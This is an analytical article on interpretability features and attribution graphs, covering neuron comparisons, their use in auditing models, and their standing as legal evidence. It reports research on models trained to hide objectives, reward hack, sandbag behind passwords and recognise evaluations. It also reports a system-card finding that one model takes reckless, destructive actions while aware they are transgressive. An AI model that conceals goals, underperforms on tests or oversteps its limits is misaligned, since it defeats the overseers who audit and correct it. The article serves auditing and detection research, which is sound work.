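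Transcoder features detected very specific concepts much better than single neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

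Neurons and transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret from their strongest activations, but neurons were noticeably harder to interpret across the full range of activations. A matching feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so one advantage of learned features may be that they leave out the weaker, more mixed activations.

### Which doubts disappear

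| Doubt about features and graphs | What happens with neurons |
|---|---|
| Another seed or dictionary size gives different features | It disappears, because the network fixes its own neurons |
| Features leave a reconstruction error | It disappears if every neuron stays, but dropping weak neurons creates a new error |
| A transcoder may calculate the answer by different steps | It disappears for the MLP, because no imitation replaces it |
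| A label may be wrong or too narrow | It remains, especially for weak activations |
| A unit may have no role in the behaviour, or a hidden backup | It remains, and still requires interventions |
| Fixed attention weights may hide the deciding step | It remains, because RelP also holds attention fixed |
| Several circuits may explain the same behaviour | It remains |

Dropping neurons from an attribution graph can introduce a large error. With all its neurons, the graph has a perfect replacement score of 1, meaning that none of the influence comes from errors. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski limited graphs to 10 to 100 active units, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, though TopK transcoders did not. A good transcoder may therefore leave less unexplained than neurons do in a graph small enough to read.

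Neurons can also be useful even if these questions remain open. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Using neurons instead of features does least to resolve doubts about which circuit is the right one. The tiny XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, all made of ordinary neurons rather than features from a trained dictionary. Larger language models have far more neurons, so finding one faithful circuit of 200 neurons doesn't rule out others that are equally faithful.

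## What features and graphs add to model evaluation

Before a language model is released, developers and outside auditors test whether it is dangerous, deceptive or more capable than it appears. Most tests examine only what the model writes. Features and attribution graphs can add evidence about what happens inside it, which evaluators can use for three purposes, each with its own standard of proof.

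| Job | Example | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | A flattery feature is unusually active, so the auditor checks whether the model flatters users | The lead is worth the time it takes to check, even if most leads turn out wrong |
| Confirm a suspected property | The auditor concludes that the model flatters users | The same evidence would be unlikely if the model did not flatter users |
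| Certify that a property is absent | The auditor concludes that the model has no hidden objective | The method would have found a hidden objective, whatever form it took |

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 models, 10 of which have a hidden objective. The auditor flags any model in which a "deception" feature activates above a fixed threshold. This flags 90% of the models with a hidden objective and 5% of the others, which means 9 of the 10 and about 50 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 59 flagged models, or about 15%, have a hidden objective. The auditor has a shorter list of models to investigate, but a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a particular model has a hidden objective.

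The detector leaves about 941 models unflagged, one of which has a hidden objective. The chance that an unflagged model has a hidden objective is therefore 0.1%, down from 1%. This is good evidence of absence if the 90% hit rate is right, but the auditor can measure that rate only on objectives that are already known. The next table shows the results if the detector catches just 30% of the objectives that matter, or if hidden objectives are more common. The false-alarm rate is 5% throughout.

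| Models with a hidden objective | Hit rate | Chance that an alarm is correct | Chance that a silent result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 16% |

If a deception feature activates on only 30% of lies, its failure to activate should barely change an auditor's belief about whether the model is lying. Feature absorption could produce a drop like this if narrower features activate instead on some kinds of lie. Repeating the test may not help either, because if the dictionary has no feature for the relevant kind of deception, every test will miss it. Ten tests would all miss only about 3% of the time if their misses were independent.

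Establishing a high hit rate also takes many known cases. A detector that catches 81% of objectives still has about a 5% chance of catching 14 out of 14, so a perfect score on 14 planted objectives doesn't rule out a miss rate of almost one in five. Real objectives may also be harder to find than planted ones. Attribution graphs are even less suited to certification, because each graph covers a single prompt.

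### A blind audit

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to reward hack, which means getting high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

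The audit shows that people can uncover an objective a model has learned to hide, at least in this one model. It is weaker evidence that they need features to do so. In a later online discussion, Marks listed the audit among the tasks on which sparse autoencoders had at first seemed the best method, but semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had then turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability methods was easier than the team had realized.

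### Persona features

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment gives stronger support for using features as a source of hypotheses. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) looked for the cause in GPT-4o.

Researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and selected 1,000 candidates whose activity had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate. Ten features stood out for making its answers malicious while leaving at least 90% of them coherent.

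The most effective of the ten features was active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by asking it to play a role. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and reversing it made the harmfully trained models less so. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned morally questionable characters from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthened them.

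Some of the evidence for this explanation doesn't depend on a dictionary. When OpenAI rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or something similar. The researchers chose the features from 1,000 candidates and tested them on the same 44 prompts they had used to choose them, so a few might have looked effective by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the main result, though, because the features worked in models trained on different kinds of bad answer.

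Wang and colleagues also propose using such features as an early warning. When they trained models on mixtures of good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at only 5% bad data, while the models' answers still showed no misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

It is less clear that this would work as an alarm. The researchers selected the feature after studying models they knew were misaligned. The models trained on 5% bad data passed the behavioural tests, so a developer who saw the alarm could not easily tell whether it was correct. The feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, but all the models came from similar short training runs. A developer would need to know how often the feature becomes more active during ordinary, harmless training.

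The researchers acknowledge that this audit was relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it and could grade it automatically. Discovery is harder when nobody knows what to look for, partly because people tend to select the features they expect. For example, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked features by how much their activity had changed, then chose among them by hand. It prioritised labels about harmful content, manipulation and mockery, as earlier studies had done. This method is reasonable for studying a known effect, but it could easily miss a cause that nobody had thought of.

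### Benchmarks that compare auditing tools

An audit with human teams is hard to repeat because the teams know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

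| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words a second model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Features gave little benefit on any type of model, though they did help in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about proposals to regulate AI. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With features, it noticed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15.

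An agent can get a useful lead from features and still miss the problem. In another case, a model cheated at programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The agent saw features for the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These results measure a whole procedure, so a low score could reflect the dictionary, the way the researchers presented its features, or the agent's use of them. For example, the feature tool collected activations from only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered every hidden behaviour. Changing the procedure can make a large difference. The honesty steering tool made the original agent worse, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used a new honesty direction and applied it differently.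 It reports success rates of 83 to 91% on the models trained with synthetic documents, compared with 35 to 39% for the original tool. This shows that a poor first result can be weak evidence about a method's potential. It does not show that features work better than they first appeared to, because the new direction came from comparing activations rather than from a dictionary.

### False alarms in a search for sandbagging

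AuditBench had no honest models as controls, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such controls. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives.

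A second team worked for up to 160 hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. The team had not used sparse autoencoders, so the researchers tried them afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

Features that could have looked suspicious were among the most active both in the sandbagging models and in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging. In the sandbagging models, they included features for programming errors, hedging and refusal. In the original model, the most active feature during the tests had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor who trusted this label might have wrongly concluded that the original model was sandbagging. Another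 feature, for acknowledging possible errors, was relatively more active when one of the models was sandbagging, but it only weakly tracked how much the model was deliberately underperforming. To spot the difference, auditors would also have needed to compare the model with versions they would not have had.

Taylor and colleagues remained divided about whether features would have helped. A simpler method was to train a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test, which restored the model's full performance on that test. Some honest models improved too, so this method was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

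### Features in system cards

Developers also report internal evidence in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Such evidence might help show whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. The model's answers won't reveal this unless they mention a possible test.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then measured its behaviour in long simulated conversations and in "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave. If a model's good behaviour depends on recognizing an evaluation, weakening that recognition should make its behaviour worse. The experiment needs the usual controls for interventions, because worse behaviour might also come from general damage to the model.

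Anthropic used features more broadly for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of third-party notes on the model's card, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder about two-thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to find features that influenced the model's behaviour. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Another page of the notes, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that monitored transcripts from the model's training using features related to deception, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and distress.

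Monitoring is a good use of features because people can read the flagged transcripts, so a false alarm wastes only some time. Interpreting a feature as the model's own state of mind requires much more evidence. A "guilt and shame" feature might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because the text resembles stories about guilt. A test would have to distinguish these explanations, for example by comparing texts where the model does something wrong with texts where it describes someone else doing so.

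In auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary prose, as well as features. These descriptions pointed to cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers checked them with independent methods.

The summary of Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for *Claude Fable 5* and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that "interpretability analyses" indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This more general term could cover features, probes or prose descriptions, so the finding shows that Anthropic's evaluations still include internal evidence, but not that features are still the main source of it. Behavioral evidence also still matters. In the card for Claude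 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Detecting a known property

Evaluators who know what they are looking for and have labelled examples can fit a linear probe directly to the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether features would improve on such probes. They used 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page.

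For each set, the researchers found the features whose average strength differed most between the two answers, and fitted a probe to up to 128 of them. They then used validation data to choose the best method for each set, first from five standard methods and then from those five plus the feature-based probes. With the feature-based probes included, they chose one for 14 of the 113 sets, but average performance on new test data fell slightly. Including them also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common. When many labels were wrong, or the text was of a new kind, feature-based probes usually did worse than an ordinary probe.

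Features may not help because the encoder computes them from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. A feature-based probe can do better only if the features make it easier to ignore misleading patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues chose difficult conditions partly because this advantage seemed most likely there.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in 2025 on detecting harmful requests, a task that matters for safety. They trained probes on one collection of requests and tested them on others, which included new attempts to disguise harmful requests and to make innocent ones look harmful. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored over 0.999 even on the new collections.

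The best single feature did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. On new requests, probes on the reconstructed activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the originals, so the dictionary had lost some relevant information.

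Features helped the researchers prepare the experiment. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, which also helped the ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such problems.

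These results, along with other groups' negative findings, led the DeepMind team to shift away from research on sparse autoencoders. Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might lose this kind of comparison, because a probe on a few features tests whether classifiers generalize better when they use a few understandable concepts, and there was little reason to expect that they would. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts. Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence against using these features to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about how well they describe the model.

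### Controlling a known property

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the relevance of the answers. A method that gets the language right 90% of the time but has a relevance of 30% scores 45, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number.

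| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference in average activations | 84.5 |
| Selected neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English, such as "Respond in German" | 67.7 |
| Difference in average feature strengths | 42.3 |

The direct method subtracts the source language's average activation from the target language's, and adds the resulting direction to the model's activations. The feature-based method instead subtracts average feature strengths. If the difference is Δ and the chosen steering strength is α, the edited activation is

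*h* + α *D*Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here *h* is the original activation, and *D* contains the feature directions. The edit keeps the reconstruction error, so both methods add a single direction to the activation. The comparison therefore shows which direction works better, and the dictionary's direction was much worse on average.

Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the result doesn't isolate the dictionary as the cause, because the two methods used different layers and only five layers had dictionaries. The choice of layers may explain part of the gap, but the direct method did best at layer 20, which had a dictionary, and the feature-based method averaged no more than 42.3 at any tested layer. The dictionary's training text may be a bigger problem. The feature-based method scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, while the direct method scored 97.6 and 84.6. The direct method was also weak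 for Swahili, scoring 49.8 compared with 83.8 for the English instruction.

### Dictionaries as a way to find the unknown

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply to the negative results. They point out that probing and steering both start from a concept someone has already specified. A dictionary is more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know the concept and wants to find it.

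In one example, researchers start with news headlines and data on how many readers clicked on them. They train a dictionary on numerical representations of the headlines, find features that predict clicks, and label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. The researchers can then test the hypothesis by marking which headlines are about protests, without using the feature again. The features led to more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model or using topic models did.

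Peng, Movva and colleagues give a similar argument for tracing a model's computation. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text. The active feature suggested that Claude had planned the rhyme, and researchers then tested this idea with interventions.

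The strongest argument for using features in model evaluation is that even unreliable ones can help with discovery. If a feature misses half of the headlines about protests, it can still alert researchers to the topic, and they can then examine every headline directly. Missing half would be a serious problem in a detector. But checking the headlines directly only catches wrong hypotheses. It doesn't recover concepts that no feature suggested, so the argument supports using features to find problems, but not to certify that there are none.

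Features also need to be compared with simpler ways of discovering problems. Semantic search did well in the blind audit, and automatically written prompts did better than features in AuditBench. The case for features would be strongest if they regularly led auditors to real problems that those methods missed when given the same amount of time.

Marks suggests that features could also help when evaluators know what concerns them but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to tell whether a model reports what it considers true or what it expects people to consider true, because the two usually agree. A probe trained on such examples could learn either. If a dictionary had a separate feature for each, people could use the labels to choose the right one. Marks and colleagues had earlier used features this way to stop a classifier from relying on gender when predicting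 people's professions. Deleting gendered words later worked too, so the method still needs a harder test.

### What to report with a finding

A finding is much easier to judge when the evaluator reports how it came about:

- The purpose of the finding: whether the feature suggested a property, confirmed it, or is supposed to show that it is absent.
- The search: how many features the evaluator examined, how they chose this one, and whether they tested it on new data. A striking feature is less surprising if it came from a search through 2.1 million.
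- The dictionary: its layer and training text, and whether it was trained on this version of the model or an earlier one.
- The error rates: how often the feature is active in models or texts with and without the property, at a stated threshold. The comparison should include innocent cases that look suspicious.
- The assumed base rate, because the same alarm can be 15% or 82% likely to be correct.
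- The best simpler method, with the same labelled examples and a similar amount of effort.
- The results of random baselines and intervention controls, if the evaluator claims that the model uses the feature.
- Any evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary, such as the model's behaviour on new prompts.

An evaluator who finds no misbehaviour should also report which kinds of misbehaviour they planted or already knew about, and how many of them the method detected. The statement "We found no active deception features" is of little use unless readers also know, for example, that the method detected 12 of 14 planted forms of deception. With that figure, they can judge how much to rely on the negative result, at least for similar forms of deception.

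## Whether such explanations could serve as legal evidence

A finding about a model's internals is harder to use in court than in an audit, because the other side can hire experts to attack it and the judge can exclude it before a jury hears it. By early December 2026, no publicly known court decision or filing had relied on sparse autoencoder features or attribution graphs, although sealed filings and private settlements might have. The best guides to how a court would treat such findings are the general rules on expert evidence and cases about other kinds of software.

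### What a party might want to prove

| Claim | What an expert might look for | What the finding would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's model discriminated by gender | A gender feature with a path to the rejection | The unedited model relied on gender, not on something that often goes with it |
| A developer's model stores a protected work | A circuit that reproduces a particular text | The model holds that text, not just general patterns that lead to the same words |
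| A defect in a model caused an injury | A circuit that produced the harmful output | Without the defect, the model would not have produced the output |

All of these claims are about what the original network does, so an accurate label alone would not prove any of them. The answer could also depend on the choice of method. Two kinds of transcoder gave conflicting results on whether Gemma 2 2B had memorized a software licence, and in a copyright case, each side could present the graph that supported its argument.

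### Evidence from an AI and evidence about one

Most legal writing on AI evidence concerns evidence that an AI produces, rather than evidence about what happens inside it. Harris (2026), in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, describes a wrongful death case in which lawyers gave Claude three security videos of a car hitting a pedestrian. Claude estimated the car's speed and stopping distance. If the lawyers offered those estimates in court, they would be using Claude's output to prove facts about the car.

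In the hiring case, the facts in dispute are about the model itself. A human expert would examine it, report on its features and answer questions under cross-examination.

In a 2023 bankruptcy case, *In re Celsius Network*, a New York court excluded a valuation report that an AI had written on an expert's instructions. The report did not cite the facts behind its conclusions, and the expert had not reviewed the underlying sources. An expert who relied on a language model's feature labels without checking them could face a similar objection.

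### The American test for expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in federal courts. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that a 2023 amendment wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule because many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh.

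Courts use factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* to judge whether a method is reliable. Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, list five: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientific community widely accepts it. Some states instead use the older *Frye* test, which is based mainly on general acceptance.

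A method doesn't have to satisfy every *Daubert* factor to be admitted. In *United States v. Sterlingov* (2024), a federal court admitted an analysis that traced cryptocurrency payments with proprietary software, even though nobody had compiled an error rate for the software. Admitted evidence can still be wrong, and the other side can still persuade the jury to give it little weight.

### The stalled rule on AI output

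Rule 702 clearly applies when a testifying expert relies on an AI tool. The law is less clear when nobody testifies as an expert, such as when a witness reports a facial recognition match without knowing how the software works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin proposes treating such statements as hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless an exception applies.

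In August 2025, the federal committee instead published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a presumption that the party must provide an expert. It then decided to consult technology experts instead of sending the new draft out for comment.

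Rule 707 is not in force. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The rule would matter for attribution graphs mainly if a party tried to submit one without an expert, such as a printout from Neuronpedia. But the draft's explanatory note is useful because it lists what a judge might ask about any AI evidence: whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators can access the system. According to the note, a court should usually reject output from a process that nobody can explain, but validation studies showing a low error rate can overcome this problem. An AI's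 output could therefore be admissible without any account of its internal steps, and any such account would also have to be shown to be reliable.

### A "gender" feature in a hiring model

Suppose an employer's model scores each job application from 0 to 1, and the employer rejects every applicant who scores below 0.50. A woman whose application mentions a women's chess club scores 0.46. Her expert examines the model with a dictionary of 65,000 features and finds one labelled "female applicant" that is active on her application. An attribution graph shows a path from this feature to the low score, and removing the feature raises the score to 0.53.

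| *Daubert* factor | What the applicant would argue | What the employer would argue |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The label and the graph both make predictions, and the expert has checked them | An edit that changes the score doesn't show how the unedited model reached it |
| Peer review | There is a large research literature, and the tools are open to anyone | The same literature documents mistaken labels and misleading graphs, and some of the main papers came out on a developer's own website |
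| Error rate | The expert can report how often the label fails on new applications | Nobody knows how often the method finds a "gender" path in a model that ignores gender |
| Standards | Researchers have published the controls that such a claim needs | No recognized body requires those controls or sets thresholds for them |
| General acceptance | Many laboratories use features to study models | Using features to find leads is different from accepting them as proof, and specialists disagree about what single features show |

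The employer's strongest argument concerns the error rate. The other arguments depend on exactly what the expert did, starting with how the expert found the feature. If each of the 65,000 features had a one in 1,000 chance of looking like a gender feature by accident, about 65 would. The finding would be much more convincing if the expert had written down the selection rule in advance and tested the chosen feature on new applications.

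To test the label, the expert has to separate gender from whatever usually accompanies it. In the employer's past data, for example, women may have taken more career breaks than men. The expert could then compare women without breaks to men with breaks. If the feature is active only on the men, the label is wrong and the model is penalizing career breaks. That would not show that the model used gender, but it could still support a different legal claim, because US employment law covers some neutral practices that disadvantage women. With the chess club, the feature might similarly respond to the word "women's" and be inactive on most female applicants.

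The employer's expert would also retrain the dictionary with other random seeds, because features often don't reappear. If four of five new dictionaries had no matching feature, the applicant's expert would have to explain why the original feature should count as evidence. A gender feature that reappeared in all five and affected the score similarly each time would be much harder to dismiss as an accident of training.

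Controls could strengthen or undermine the causal claim. Removing the feature raised the score by 0.07. If 1,000 random edits of the same size moved the score by at most 0.01, the feature's direction matters. If they often moved it by 0.06, the result is little evidence about gender. The expert would also need to keep the reconstruction error in place during the edit. Because different circuits can explain the same output, the expert would also have to show that the feature's path doesn't depend on one type of transcoder.

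Even if the path is real, it may not have changed the decision. Suppose the model has a second path that raises women's scores by 0.06, perhaps because training had partly corrected an earlier bias. Changing every sign of gender in the application would remove both effects and raise the score only to 0.47, so the model would still have rejected her. The employer would argue that gender made no difference. The applicant could reply that federal employment law allows a claim when sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated the decision. It is unclear whether a court would treat a quantity inside a model as a motive.

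A judge could reasonably exclude testimony that the feature proves discrimination but allow a narrower statement, such as "this edit raised the applicant's score by 0.07, and equally large random edits raised it by at most 0.01". That statement rests on a measured comparison and doesn't depend on the feature's label. The applicant would still need the label tests to connect the edit to gender.

### What DNA software had

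Courts have already accepted evidence from some complex software that most jurors could not follow. When several people's DNA is mixed in one sample, programs such as STRmix calculate how much more likely the sample is if a suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude a STRmix result about DNA on a gun.

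The court could point to evidence on each *Daubert* factor. Laboratories can test STRmix on mixtures made from the DNA of known people. In one study the court cited, the software correctly excluded about 99% of roughly 300,000 people whose DNA was not in the mixtures. Dozens of peer-reviewed articles had examined the program, and many forensic laboratories used it.

Feature analysis has no known error rate, because nobody knows how a real hiring model actually reaches its decisions. But researchers could make test cases, as they have for auditing tools. They could train 100 models to use gender and 100 to ignore it, then have experts analyse all 200 without knowing which were which.

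| Experts report a gender path in | Models trained to use gender | Models trained to ignore it | How much more often in models that use gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 3 times |
| Result B | 90 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 90 times |

A reported gender path would be weak evidence under result A and strong evidence under result B. But 100 clean models are too few to measure a very low error rate. Even if the experts made no false reports, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The test models would also have to resemble the employer's model in their design, training and job data. Otherwise, the employer could object that the error rate doesn't apply to this case.

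False alarms and misses matter to different parties. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three methods of detecting watermarks, the hidden statistical marks that some language models leave in their text, and concluded that none met more than two of the *Daubert* factors. The detectors missed 70 to 83% of unaltered watermarked texts, but two of the three raised no false alarms on 237 control texts. A positive result from those two would therefore be fairly good evidence, while a negative result would be almost worthless. Likewise, an applicant who relies on an active gender feature needs a low rate of false alarms, while an employer who relies on an inactive one needs a low rate of misses.

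It also matters who does the validation. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), the prosecution relied on seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele, another DNA program. The New Jersey court noted that the program's developer had written six of them and had a financial interest in the result. Much of the best evidence on attribution graphs comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. A court might therefore want independent replication if a developer used such a graph to defend itself.

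### Getting access to the model

An applicant can't commission any of this work without access to the model. Her expert would need the weights, or a way to record and edit activations while the model runs, along with suitable text and enough computing power to train several dictionaries. The expert would also need the same version of the model that scored the application, which the developer may have since replaced. If the employer bought the model from a vendor that is not a party to the case, the vendor has stronger legal protection against being forced to hand anything over.

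According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a company can oppose a claimant's access to material by arguing that the claimant has not shown why access is necessary, and also that trade secrets or privacy protect the material. But the claimant often can't show this need without first seeing the material.

Courts have ruled both ways on whether defendants may examine the source code of DNA analysis software. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's source code, partly because published descriptions already explained the method. In *Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access. The defence could point to a similar program, FST, whose source code showed that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. This omission was not in the documentation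 and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over TrueAllele's source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21.

Claimants who do get evidence tend to win. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including hiring, housing, credit and criminal justice. Stewart counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment or injunction for the claimant, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

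| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Any (full or partial) | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Stewart cautions that the gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly reflects selection effects. For example, a judge may dismiss a weak case before the claimant can obtain evidence, so the weakness of the case could explain both the lack of access and the loss. The coding may also widen the gap. When it was unclear whether claimants had any access, Stewart counted them as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such claimants probably had stronger cases to begin with. One person did all the coding. The 9% also rests on only 11 resolved cases, and it would rise to 64% if all 17 open cases without access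 succeeded.

These data don't show that claimants need a model's weights. Claimants with partial access had the system's outputs, or could infer patterns from aggregate data, but lacked its inputs or logic. They won 56 of 58 resolved cases. All six failures with full access involved online platforms with legal immunity for the content at issue, so more evidence would not have helped those claimants. Even full access did not require weights, because comparable cases could substitute for the system's logic.

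Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who can't see inside a model may learn as much by sending it many queries and examining its logs. They propose that courts consider such reasonable alternatives and start from the legal claim when deciding how much access to grant. If the model's internals matter, a court could let an expert work on the company's own computers under a confidentiality order. If the vendor built its product on an open model such as Qwen3, a claimant might also start with a public dictionary of features for that model. Finding a gender feature there would not prove what the vendor's version does, but it might help justify a request for access.

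### European duties to explain and disclose

European law gives people some rights to information without requiring anyone to examine the inside of a neural network. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including hiring systems, and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. People who believe such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

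An employer could probably meet this duty by explaining that the model scored the application, which information counted most, and how the score affected the decision. The article doesn't mention weights, features or circuits, and it doesn't give the applicant a way to check the explanation. An employer might offer a simplified attribution graph because it is easy to read, even if the graph leaves out the step that mattered.

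The EU's data protection law gives people a related right to information about automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. The court suggested it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company can work that out by changing the inputs and running the model again.

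The revised Product Liability Directive deals with evidence more directly. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If claimants present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

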